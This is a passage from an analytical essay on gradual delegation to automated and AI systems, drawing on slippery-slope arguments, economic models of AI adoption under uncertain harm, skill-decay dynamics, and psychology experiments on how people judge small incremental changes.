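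Comparing with the start is not enough. In Elson's model, every setting up to 15 is better than 0, so a man who only compared each setting with the start would pass the best one and keep going for five more turns. He should also watch whether the total has begun to fall. A baseline also becomes outdated. If the company doubles in size, its staff will need longer to take over the payments again, even if the manager has delegated nothing new.

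A person can make the comparison perfectly and may still not stop. Quinn lets the self-torturer try all the settings once a week before he decides, so he knows exactly how bad the high ones are, but the next turn still looks like a good bargain. He can see from the comparison how far he has come, but he still has to decide to refuse the next turn.

### When one step makes the next more likely

In a causal slippery slope, taking one step makes the next more likely by changing costs, attitudes or power, whereas removing one grain in the heap puzzle doesn't make anybody more likely to remove another. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision that someone might like makes it materially more likely that others will make a decision she opposes. The second decision can be sudden, and it need not be a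 larger version of the first. He describes several ways this can happen, using as an example the fear that gun registration will lead to confiscation.

One is that the first step makes the second easier. Once the government has a register, it knows which houses to search. In the payments office, the company had to connect the system to its bank and satisfy its auditors before the system could pay even a $50 bill. After that, the company could raise the limit to $50,000 just by changing a setting.

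A small step can also change people's attitudes. Volokh suggests that people who have to register their guns may come to see owning one as a privilege that the government can take away. Clerks who have watched the system pay small bills without a signature for a year may come to think of signatures as a formality, and so object less when the manager drops them for large bills.

Other people let a change pass because it is small. Volokh's example is a voter who is too busy to worry about registration. The company's finance director would probably fight a proposal to raise the ceiling from $500 to $50,000 at once, but a $50 increase isn't worth her time. It is reasonable for her to let each small increase pass, but enough of them would bring the ceiling to $50,000. Experiments can test how readily people overlook such changes.

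Political momentum comes from success. Gun control campaigners who win on registration may find it easier to persuade legislators of the next measure. The payments manager introduced her system on time and saved money, so colleagues support her next proposal, and those with doubts keep quiet because they expect to lose.

Volokh also describes changes in political power, which may be the most serious mechanism for delegation. If gun registration is a nuisance, fewer people will buy guns, which leaves fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Similarly, when the clerks left, the payments office lost the people most likely to object.

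Avoiding the sorites fallacy won't prevent any of this. A manager may reject the tolerance premise, compare every step with the baseline and correctly judge that step 3 is harmless in itself, but step 3 may still make step 4 cheaper for her successor. She needs to weigh the benefit of the first step against the harm of the later one, multiplied by how much the first step raises its probability. Suppose letting the system pay small bills saves $100,000 over five years, and losing the ability to pay by hand would cost $1 million. If the first step raises the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points, the expected cost is $20,000 and she should probably go ahead. At 15 points it is $150,000, which is more than she saves.

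Volokh does not think a slippery slope is always a good reason to refuse. Countries accept police forces, although some police forces have helped to create police states. Refusing the first step can also cause the result it was meant to prevent. If the manager won't automate even the smallest bills, an impatient board may outsource the whole department. The manager's estimate of how much one step raises the chance of another will usually be rough, and people who already dislike the first step have a motive to exaggerate that effect.

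### Stopping in good time

Defenders of small steps can answer the heap argument without finding the boundary, because people often stop in time without knowing exactly where it is. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's example, someone takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never make the memo late, yet she closes the browser with enough time left to finish, and she doesn't need a rule for which second to choose. The manager could likewise stop somewhere sensible between $500 and $50,000.

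This is a good answer to the heap argument, but it makes assumptions about the person who has to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that the self-torturer decides under certainty and "fully controls the outcome". She knows what each setting feels like, and nobody else can turn the dial. The answer works for gradual delegation only if whoever delegates keeps the knowledge, will and power to stop.

The memo writer knows her deadline and roughly how fast she writes. In one of Elson's examples, a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a marker made of stones, before nightfall. He has ten hours to move 15 stones and thinks each will take half an hour, so he expects to finish even if he watches television for two and a half hours. If each stone actually takes forty minutes, he needs all ten hours and can no longer finish once he starts watching. Similarly, if the manager doesn't know how long it takes to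 retrain a clerk, or when the vendor might go bankrupt, she may already be too late while feeling that she has plenty of time.

The manager's will to stop can also weaken as the steps go by. Volokh quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's comparison with people who are giving up smoking and keep no cigarettes in the house because they expect weaker moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes similar arrangements. A worker who keeps spending her retirement savings can join a scheme that deducts them from her pay and charges a penalty for withdrawals, and Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens. A Schelling fence, a recognisable stopping point that people commit in advance to defending, is meant to serve the same purpose. Bratman's advice to stick to a plan is more convincing here than it was for the self-torturer. A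 perfectly rational man can pass setting 25 and still stop at 26, but the manager's colleagues will cite her first exception when they ask for a second.

The power to stop is the hardest of the three to keep. The self-torturer can refuse the next turn at any setting, but the payments manager doesn't decide when clerks retire, and her board may overrule her to keep up with competitors. In a whole economy, nobody may have that power, since thousands of firms each delegate a little more and none can stop the others.

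Stopping also leaves the earlier steps in place. Much of the self-torturer's trouble comes from having a dial that only goes up. If he could turn it down, he could try setting 11, regret it and go back to 10. The manager can lower the payment ceiling again only while she has staff to take over the larger bills.

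## Mathematical models of gradual adoption

The payments manager's choice of where to stop depends on things she can only estimate, such as how likely harm is and whether she would hear about it in time. Mathematical models make such guesses explicit and show what follows from them. Several recent models relevant to incremental delegation give different results, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how people find out that something is going wrong. Nobody has calibrated any of them to advanced AI, so their numbers show how much an assumption matters, but not how fast to delegate.

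### When only use reveals harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, supposes that people discover a harm only by using the technology. Gans's 2024 manuscript of the paper sets out the model. A planner, meaning someone who decides for society as a whole, chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. The symbols are:

- x₁ and x₂, the shares of possible uses that she hands to AI in the first and second periods, from 0 (none) to 1 (all);
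- b, the benefit of full adoption in one period;
- μ, the probability that the technology is harmful;
- d, the damage that full adoption does in one period if the technology is harmful, which is larger than b;
- δ, the discount factor, or what a unit of benefit in the second period is worth in the first.

Partial adoption brings a proportional share of the benefit and the damage. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x₁, so handing over half the uses gives her an even chance of discovering the harm. If she hears nothing, she lowers her probability of harm from μ to

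μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ].

Suppose that b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who could never learn anything would adopt AI if the probability of harm, μ, were below 0.25, because the average result, 1 − 4μ, would then be positive.

Now suppose she can learn from adopting and can drop the technology without penalty. If μ is 0.35, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but she then knows for certain whether the technology is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is safe, in which case she gains 1 in the second period. That prospect is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585 today, which is more than the loss, so she should adopt fully even though she expects to lose at first. Her total expected payoff, 1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ), stays positive until μ reaches about 0.39, above which she should not adopt at all.

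If adoption is irreversible, x₂ can't be smaller than x₁. As long as a quiet first period would lead her to adopt fully in the second, her expected payoff is

(b − μd)(x₁ + δ) + δμ(d − b) × x₁(1 − x₁).

The first part is the average benefit of adoption if she learns nothing. The second is the value of learning. It contains x₁ because that is her chance of discovering a harm, and 1 − x₁ because only the uses she has not yet handed over can still be protected. A tiny trial is unlikely to reveal a harm, and full adoption would reveal it only after she had handed over every use. The best share for learning alone is one half, and favorable odds raise the best overall share above that.

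She should therefore adopt fully only up to a probability of about 0.15, and partially up to about 0.29. At that point the right share drops from about 41% to zero.

| Probability of harm | Share to adopt, no learning | Share to adopt, reversible | Share to adopt, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | All | All | All |
| 0.20 | All | All | 69% |
| 0.27 | None | All | 45% |
| 0.35 | None | All | None |
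| 0.45 | None | None | None |

Two of the manuscript's limits don't follow from its payoffs. The formula for reversible adoption has a sign error, so it would give 0.61 here instead of the correct 0.39. The upper limit for partial, irreversible adoption would be 0.33 instead of the correct 0.29, because it requires only that full adoption is worthwhile after a quiet first period, not that the whole plan is better than doing nothing.

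The reversible column is a problem for supporters of small steps, who favor them partly because people can undo them. In this model, a planner who can fully undo a step has no reason to make it small, and partial adoption makes sense only when she can't take it back. This result assumes that one period's damage is bounded and stops as soon as she withdraws. That is roughly true if the payments system can only pay bills under $500, but not if it can release unchecked payments of any size, because one bad week could bankrupt the company before anyone learned from it.

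In Gans's model, when adoption is irreversible and the probability of harm is 0.2, the chance to learn makes the planner hold back about a third of the uses she would otherwise have handed over at once. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary for general readers, therefore overstates his result when it presents him as reversing the precautionary argument and removing the reason to delay. Gans's own advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) is milder, recommending small-scale experiments, run while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause in development. His model only partly supports keeping these experiments small, since a trial that covers 5% of uses has a 5% chance of finding the harm.

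### When time reveals harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make nearly the opposite assumption, that society learns about the danger over time, however little it uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" because it resembles testing a product before anyone sells it.

In their model, the economy has many sectors, and each can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random time, and from then on the technology does damage every year in each sector that uses it. Some of those sectors can't switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

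For a single sector, let

- y be its yearly output with the old technology, which grows at rate g;
- Y be its yearly output with the new technology, which grows at a faster rate G;
- D be the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Y;
- μ be the current probability that a disaster is in store;
- λ be the rate at which the disaster arrives if there is one, so that the average wait is 1/λ years;
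- η be the probability that the sector can't switch back;
- ρ be the discount rate, which is higher than G.

The main version of the model takes D to be at least 1, so that after a disaster the technology does at least as much harm as good. The sector should then adopt the new technology when

Y − y > μλη × [y/(ρ − g) + (D − 1)Y/(ρ − G)].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. On the right, μλη is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is the sector's loss if that happens, which is the old output it could otherwise have gone back to plus the amount by which the damage exceeds its new output. Dividing by ρ − g or ρ − G gives the present value of an amount that keeps growing forever.

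Waiting a year gives up one year's extra output, whereas getting trapped causes losses in every later year. The planner therefore waits until μ has fallen far enough and lets the least dangerous sectors adopt AI first.

Acemoglu and Lensman try this out with round numbers. The discount rate is 4%, old output grows by 2% a year, and the two technologies start out equally good. A disaster is in store with probability 0.2, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors that use the new technology would get stuck with it. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from one to five times output. The condition gives these shares of sectors:

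| Years without disaster | Probability that one is in store | Share using AI, if its output grows 2.6% a year | Share using AI, if its output grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption is gradual in both cases and typically convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up. It reaches every sector in about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

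A better technology can warrant slower adoption, because faster growth can raise the expected loss more than the gain. Suppose a sector in year 40 produces 100 with the old technology, and its damage would be three times its output. At the lower growth rate, the new technology would add about 27 this year, against an expected loss of 19, so the sector should adopt it. At the higher rate it would add 105, against an expected loss of 172, so it should wait. Faster growth roughly quadruples the gain but multiplies the loss by nine, because the damage grows along with the technology and the planner counts it far into the future. The gains also extend far into the future, but the planner gives up very little of them by starting a few years later.

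The result depends on how bad the damage is. If a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, so that the technology remained worth having even after a disaster, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Faster growth can also raise adoption in the early years, as in year 20 of the table, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

Private firms adopt AI faster than the planner would, because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. In one example, a firm's own damage is the square root of society's, so a sector that would do four units of damage bears only two. After 30 years at the lower growth rate, about 92% of sectors would have adopted AI, compared with the 29% the planner would choose. Acemoglu and Lensman note that firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order, moving fastest where it does the most harm to everyone else, for example in spreading profitable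 disinformation on social media. A tax on use, set separately for each sector, would correct both the speed and the order. Regulators who can't set such taxes can still do some good by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

The weak point is the assumption that people learn just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used, but they allow that early adoption might teach more or add to the risk. Their assumption is often reasonable for a single company. The payments manager can read about other companies' frauds without handing over another invoice. But if every manager waits for the others, there will be nothing to read about. Gans raises the same problem for countries, which can learn from each other's policies and so have too little reason to run their own trials.

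In a third model, intermediate between the two, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release an AI system at once or restrict it to a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. This works well if limited trials are informative.

### When silence means little

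Gans's planner and Acemoglu and Lensman's planner both treat no news as good news. Sometimes it is no news at all.

Gans's model can be changed so that the harm stays invisible until every use has passed to AI. A planner who overlooks this, and who can't reverse adoption, starts with a probability of harm of 0.2 and adopts AI for 69% of uses, as before. When nothing goes wrong, she lowers her probability to about 0.07, but it is still 0.2 because her trial could not have revealed the harm.

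If she starts at 0.2, the mistake does not change what she does next, because full adoption is worthwhile on average up to 0.25. But it does at 0.27, where she adopts 45% as an experiment, hears nothing, lowers her probability to 0.17 and adopts the rest. She expects a gain, but the true average result is a loss. She should not have adopted anything, because the only reason to do so at 0.27 was to learn, and a partial trial could teach her nothing. Her caution was useless even at 0.2, where a planner who knew this and cared only about the average result would have adopted everything at once.

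Harm that takes a long time to appear causes a similar problem. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who can raise or lower some quantity, such as the planet's temperature or the number of people infected in an epidemic. Crossing a hidden threshold triggers a catastrophe, but the catastrophe arrives only after a random delay, and the planner can't observe the trigger. They compare her to someone skating out from the shore over thinning ice. The skater hears the first crack, which the planner doesn't, and may still have time to turn back. The damage depends on how far out the skater is when the ice breaks.

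This differs from Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which the disaster is either in store or not, whatever the planner does. Here she causes it by going too far, and she may already have done so. Liski and Salanié call the probability that she has, given that nothing has happened yet, the legacy of the past. It equals

π = 1 − (1 − F)/p,

where F is the probability, as judged at the very beginning, that the threshold lies below the highest level she has ever reached, and p is the probability, also judged at the beginning, that no catastrophe would have arrived by now.

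Suppose the payments manager raised delegation in a single jump t years ago and has kept it at that level. Then p = 1 − F + F × e^(−λt), where 1/λ is the average delay in years and e is about 2.718. With F = 0.2, the legacy starts at 0.2 and falls with each quiet year, reaching 0.07 after about 1.16 average delays. If the harm from delegating too much took three years to surface on average, she would have to keep delegation at the same level for about three and a half years to be as confident as Gans's planner is after one quiet period.

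The formula also shows the effect of spacing out the steps. Suppose there are eight steps, each with a 2.5% chance of being the one that crosses the threshold, and an average delay of one year. If the manager takes all eight at once, the chance that she has already triggered the catastrophe is 20%. If she takes them three months apart and nothing has happened by the time she takes the eighth, it is about 11%. If she takes them a year apart, it is about 5%.

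The eight steps together have a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, however slowly the manager takes them. Going slowly may let her find out that she has crossed it before she has taken them all. This benefit depends on how much risk she takes on within an average delay. If she split each step into ten, with a 0.25% chance each, and took one every nine days, the chance that trouble was already on its way would still be about 10% at the end. If she took one every three months, that chance would stay below 2%, but the whole series would take about twenty years.

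What she should do about a legacy depends on whether retreating would help. Let D be the damage if the catastrophe arrives at the present level, and D′ the extra damage from going one unit higher. Let h be the chance that the threshold lies within the next unit, if she has not crossed it already, and let ρ be the discount rate. For a planner who has been moving upwards and now stops, the gain from one more unit must equal

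λ/(λ + ρ) × [(1 − π)hD + πD′].

The fraction in front discounts the damage for the delay. If she has not crossed the threshold, one more unit risks the whole damage D. If she has already crossed it, the catastrophe will happen anyway, and the extra unit only adds D′ to the damage.

When retreating would do little to reduce the harm, D′ is small, and a higher legacy leads the planner to go further because she may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism and derive it from ordinary assumptions about a rational planner. A growing suspicion of danger may therefore not make people slow down.

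When the legacy is high and retreating greatly reduces the damage, the planner should instead retreat at once, wait while years without a catastrophe make her more optimistic, and then advance again, possibly beyond the level from which she first retreated. In the paper's epidemic example, a government that puts a high value on lives imposes an early, strict lockdown and later lets infections rise.

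The payments office is closer to the second case, at least while it still has clerks. If the manager has expanded the system's powers quickly, she could have the clerks go back to checking most payments for a year or two, then resume expanding its powers once any delayed trouble has had time to appear. She would never do this under a policy of moving forward one small step at a time, and she could not resume under a permanent ceiling.

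The model assumes its planner knows the average delay before trouble appears and has a sensible distribution for the threshold, and its formulas need both. A manager who doesn't know whether the delay is one year or ten can't tell whether three quiet years mean anything. For advanced AI, nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the delay.

### When delegation wears away skill

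All these planners are as competent at the end as they were at the beginning. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop that assumption. Their model follows one person who faces many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI system. It has two quantities that change over time:

- θ, the person's skill, from 0 (the level of someone who never practises) to 1 (perfect);
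- p, the share of tasks that the person delegates, from 0 to 1.

It also has three fixed numbers: the AI's skill θₐ, the rate Δ at which unused skill decays, and the speed κ at which the person changes how much to delegate. The two equations are

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

Skill changes at the rate dθ/dt and delegation at the rate dp/dt. In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what the person learns from the tasks they still do, and they learn more when they have more left to learn. The term Δpθ is the skill they lose through tasks they no longer do. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures how badly the person does a task and (1 − θₐ)² how badly the AI does it, so delegation grows whenever the AI does better. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

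If the level of delegation is fixed, the person's skill always settles at a single value. If delegation can respond to results, there are two stable outcomes. Either the person reaches perfect skill and delegates nothing, or their skill falls to 0 and they delegate everything.

A saddle lies between the two outcomes. Skill and delegation stay constant at this point, but almost any small push away from it leads to one outcome or the other. Skill there must equal the AI's skill, or delegation would change. Learning must also equal decay, which happens when the share delegated is (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With an AI skill (θₐ) of 0.5 and a decay rate (Δ) of 2, the saddle is at skill 0.5 and delegation one third.

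A boundary through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. Suppose two people both start with a skill of 0.4, and κ is 3, the default in Huang and Vishnoi's illustrations. In the model, the first person starts by delegating 20% of tasks and delegates a little more for a while, but her skill soon passes 0.5, after which she does better than the AI and gradually takes the work back. The second starts at 30%. His skill rises slowly to about 0.43 and then declines, and he ends up delegating everything.

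The second person never misjudges a step. The AI is better than he is at every moment, so each increase in delegation improves that day's results. He would have overtaken the AI with practice, but his daily comparison leaves this out. In the terms of the sorites debate, this is a causal slippery slope, because delegating more makes him worse at the job, which gives him a good reason to delegate even more.

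Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable AI enlarges the set of starting points that lead to the low-skill outcome. In their simulations, it can also lengthen the period in which delegation appears beneficial. In a variant where people learn something by studying the AI's work, they keep a little skill even in the low-skill outcome, but both outcomes remain possible.

In these equations, a cap on delegation can also remove the low-skill outcome. Suppose the AI's skill is still 0.5 and the decay rate is still 2, but a rule keeps p at or below 0.2. The bracket in the first equation is smallest when p is at the cap, where it equals 0.8(1 − θ) − 0.4θ, or 0.8 − 1.2θ. This is positive whenever skill is below two thirds, so anyone below that level improves, however low their initial skill, and eventually passes 0.5. They then do better than the AI, so they delegate less and move toward the high-skill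 outcome.

Any cap on delegation below one third, the level at the saddle, has the same effect. With a cap of 0.4, a person can instead get stuck at the cap and never take the work back. Their skill is then about 0.43, which is much better than 0 but still below the AI's.

The cap on delegation has to tighten as the AI improves. If the AI's skill rises to 0.8, the saddle moves down to a delegation of one ninth, and a person under the 0.2 cap can settle at a skill of two thirds, a little worse than the AI and always delegating as much as the cap allows. The 0.2 cap still prevents collapse, because the person's skill can't settle below two thirds however good the AI becomes.

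Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe patterns of behaviour, not to predict anyone's skill. They cite experiments in which people did worse after losing AI help, but they did not fit the equations to those results. The model assumes that practice eventually makes a person perfect, and therefore better than any AI with a skill below 1, so losing skill always reduces output in the long run. This assumption matters especially for advanced AI, because in a task where the AI outperforms the best human expert, delegating everything might not reduce output at all for as long as the system kept working. The payments office at step 8 was in roughly that position.

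## Experiments on how people judge a series of small changes

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person can compare his work with the AI's correctly every day and still lose his skill. Real supervisors may also misjudge what they see. Volokh's busy voter lets a change pass because it is small, and psychologists have tested whether people do this. They usually show one group a slow change and another group a sudden change with the same end result. The results conflict, and a replication of the experiment most similar to the payments office case failed.

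### Pennies in a jar

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, put 76 people in roughly the position of an auditor whose client pays better for a lenient report. Each participant saw 16 photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. The participant could reject the estimate or sign a statement that it was within 10% of the truth. Signing earned 4% of the estimate. The computer checked one decision in ten, and a participant caught signing for an estimate outside the 10% range lost $5.

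For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds, then jumped to $14 in round 11. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 also in round 11. After that, both groups judged the same estimates.

| Round | Signed after a slow rise | Signed after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | 61% | 32% |
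| 15 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |
| All six | 52% | 24% |

The difference between the groups is about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Greed alone would not explain the difference, since both groups had the same incentives. Those incentives were also weak. Signing for $14 earned 56 cents but carried a one in ten chance of losing $5, so a participant who knew the estimate was false stood to gain about six cents on average.

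In the right-hand column, only one person in 38 signed for the first $14 estimate after a jump, but over a third signed for the last one a few minutes later, although the estimates had stopped rising. This is some evidence against the view that sudden changes keep people alert. Gino and Bazerman suggest that these participants got used to the false figures or began to doubt their own eyes.

In a second experiment, 74 people approved or rejected 12 estimates and then made four of their own, earning money if they were accurate. Their guesses averaged $11.14 after a slow rise and $10.23 after a sudden jump. The slow rise had apparently shifted their view of the jar, but not nearly as far as the $14 that many of them had just approved, so some of them probably approved figures they didn't believe. The approval rates, 43% and 12%, resembled those of the first experiment, though the statistical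 test reported for them lists 200 observations, and 74 people judging two estimates each would produce 148.

A much bigger problem is that Max Bazerman, one of the paper's two authors, took part in a direct replication of one of its studies, and it did not confirm the original result. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for the data in their joint papers, that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research* describes allegations of data fraud against Gino over other work. The failed replication, which Bazerman gave as his reason, can't establish what went wrong in the original study, but the paper's findings should count for very little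 now that he has disowned them.

Even a sound version of the experiment would have tested small steps under unfavourable conditions. Participants didn't learn about their mistakes until the experiment was over, so they couldn't correct course. A manager who hears from an angry supplier within a week has a better chance of doing so.

### Standards that move with experience

The penny-jar result depends on people judging each estimate by the ones before it. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence that recent experience shifts people's standards. Participants sorted a long series of dots into blue and purple, and when blue dots became rare, they started to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, participants started to see threats in neutral faces, and when unethical requests became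 rare, they started to object to innocuous ones. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about the effect or paid them to resist it.

This supports part of the sorites worry, because people's standards shifted even when they tried to hold them constant. But their standards became stricter, whereas the worry is that standards will loosen. If the payments system makes fewer and fewer errors, clerks who behave like these participants will become fussier, and may start rejecting drafts over a missing comma.

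A clerk checking drafts might also become careless. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the dot experiments with a large body of research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets are rare, searchers miss a higher proportion of them because they become less willing to call a doubtful item a target. Checking drafts involves both sorting and searching, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

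In either case, the number of drafts that clerks reject is a poor measure of how well the system works. Rejections could fall because the system has improved or because the clerks have stopped looking carefully. The manager could tell the difference by slipping a few deliberately faulty drafts into the pile each week, at a constant rate, and counting how many the clerks reject.

Laboratory tasks like these last about an hour. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied people's reactions to changes that lasted for years. They collected 2.18 billion posts that Twitter users in the continental United States wrote between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted the posts about weather in each county each week. They compared the counts with local temperatures, measured against a fixed 1981–1990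 baseline. Some places had warmed or cooled much more than others at a given time of year, so they could test whether people who had lived with unusual temperatures for longer posted less about them.

In cold weather, a week 3 °C colder than the old average at first prompted extra posts about the weather, but after more than five years of such weeks it no longer did. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years. Interest in hot, humid weather faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise and depends on leaving out drier places.

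To test whether people had stopped mentioning the weather because it no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention it. Extreme temperatures made these posts gloomier, and still did so after five to ten years. People had stopped remarking on something that continued to make them unhappy, which the researchers call a "boiling frog" effect.

They also applied their estimate of the moving baseline to climate projections for a scenario of very high emissions. By 2100 the United States is much warmer than a fixed baseline, but because people's baseline moves, the typical year is only slightly warmer than they expect, and about a quarter of years seem cool.

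This is an observational study, and it measures what people choose to post about, which may differ from what they notice. Someone can know that winters have changed and be tired of saying so. Still, it is the strongest evidence here for writing down a baseline at the start. It also roughly suggests how quickly memory might fail. If people judged offices as they judge weather, which is a big assumption, the clerks would easily see how far the company had moved in two years but struggle to see how far it had moved in ten.

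### One large bribe or two smaller steps

These studies tested observers. When people decide whether to do something wrong themselves, approaching it gradually sometimes makes them less likely to do it in full.

*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments with a bidding game. In the first, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for a $120,000 contract. Equal bids split the contract. Some players could bribe the official in charge with a private holiday, which guaranteed them an advantage in later rounds. Others could first invite him to a banquet, which gave them an advantage only some of the time, and then offer the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total.

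In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, Jacobs reports that the odds of a player giving the severe bribe were 4.82 times higher when the offer came abruptly than when it came gradually. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, the share of players who gave it rose by a smaller factor. If 20% gave it by the gradual route, for example, about 55% would have done so by the abrupt route. The later experiments, including one online and two with real money at stake, had the same result. Players rated the severe bribe as worse than the mild one, so they weren't confused about the ethics.

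Two of the researchers suggest in Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption* that people find it easier to keep a good opinion of themselves after a single bad act than after a series of them. The result may also have a simpler cause, since players on the gradual route had two chances to refuse and those on the abrupt route had one. If 60% of people would agree to any given bribe, and each decision were independent, 36% would agree to two in a row.

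Supporters of incremental delegation can cite this result. A vendor who offers to replace the whole payments office at half price if the company signs by Friday presents the kind of golden opportunity that tempted these players. If a manager must instead ask her board to approve each step, the board has several chances to say no.

Other experiments on dishonesty had the opposite result. In *The Slippery Slope*, published in the Journal of Applied Psychology, people cheated at twice the rate of those in the other conditions when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six further experiments, in which repeated cheating could turn into constant cheating. Gradual change made that shift easier, and drawing people's attention to their self-interest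 made it harder.

These findings are compatible if the size of the steps matters. A banquet and a holiday are two separate bribes, and a player can hardly give either without noticing, whereas cheating a little more than last time is easier to excuse. The payments manager's moves from $500 to $5,000 and then to $50,000 resemble the bribes, because somebody has to decide on each one and could refuse. Raising the ceiling by $50 at a time is closer to the cheating experiments. Köbis and colleagues' result therefore supports fairly large, clearly marked steps over tiny ones, contrary to the view that smaller is always safer.

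The comparison is limited, though, because all these experiments concern acts that people know or suspect to be wrong, and the explanations for their results involve guilt and self-image. The manager who lets a reliable system pay small bills has nothing to feel guilty about, so whatever restrained the players who gave a banquet and stopped there may not restrain her.

### Where people refused to continue

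In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. The switches rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15, and an experimenter told anybody who hesitated to carry on. In one version, 26 of 40 people continued to 450 volts.

Milgram never compared small steps with large ones. He changed other things, such as how close the victim was, so his experiments don't show how many people would have obeyed an order to begin at 450 volts. Writers often make the reasonable guess that the small steps kept people going, because someone who has just given 195 volts has little reason to refuse to give 210.

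*Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) combined data from eight of Milgram's experiments, in which participants were told to give a victim increasingly strong electric shocks. In all eight, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the victim first asked to be released. Experiments with less obedience overall had more refusals at that point, and Packer found no such relationship at any other voltage. The victim's growing cries of pain did not have a similar effect.

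When participants refused seems to have depended on when the victim first protested, not on the 150-volt level itself. In the version that Milgram published first, the victim made no spoken protest but pounded on the wall at 300 volts. None of the 40 participants refused before that, and five stopped there.

This supports the idea that a noticeable marker can interrupt a series of small steps, but it is weak support for drawing a line at some number. Milgram's machine already had labels dividing the scale into bands, with "very strong shock" beginning at 195 volts and "danger: severe shock" at 375, and refusals did not peak at either. The comparison is not quite fair, since the people most inclined to refuse had already left by then. But unlike a label, the request at 150 volts meant that participants also had to decide whether to continue against a man's will. Until then, they could treat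 the question as only how much more pain was acceptable.

In the payments office, a $10,000 ceiling labels a point on the scale. The first contract that nobody at the company has read would change the question, and so would the day when only one employee can still run the payments by hand. The manager could agree beforehand that either event will stop the process until the board has discussed it.

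A marker alone may not make people stop. In the shock experiment, the marker was 150 volts, when the victim asked to be let out. In the version where 26 people went to the end, most people, 33 in all, heard him ask and gave him another shock. Only seven of those 33 stopped later. Passing the marker may have weakened their resistance, or the people who passed it may have been more obedient to begin with.

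### Turning a slope into a step

If people respond to distinct events better than to gradual trends, it may help to present a trend as a series of events. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They showed some people a graph of a town's winter temperatures, which rose slowly and unevenly over many years, and showed others whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. Both displays described the same warming, but people who saw the lake record judged the effect of climate change to be greater. They tended to see a sudden change that was not in the underlying trend.

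The payments manager could use the same method. If the quarterly report charts how many hours the staff would need to take over the payments, the line will rise slowly and readers will soon stop looking at it. They would find it harder to ignore a row of boxes, one per quarter, with a tick if two employees managed to run a full day's payments by hand and a cross if they failed.

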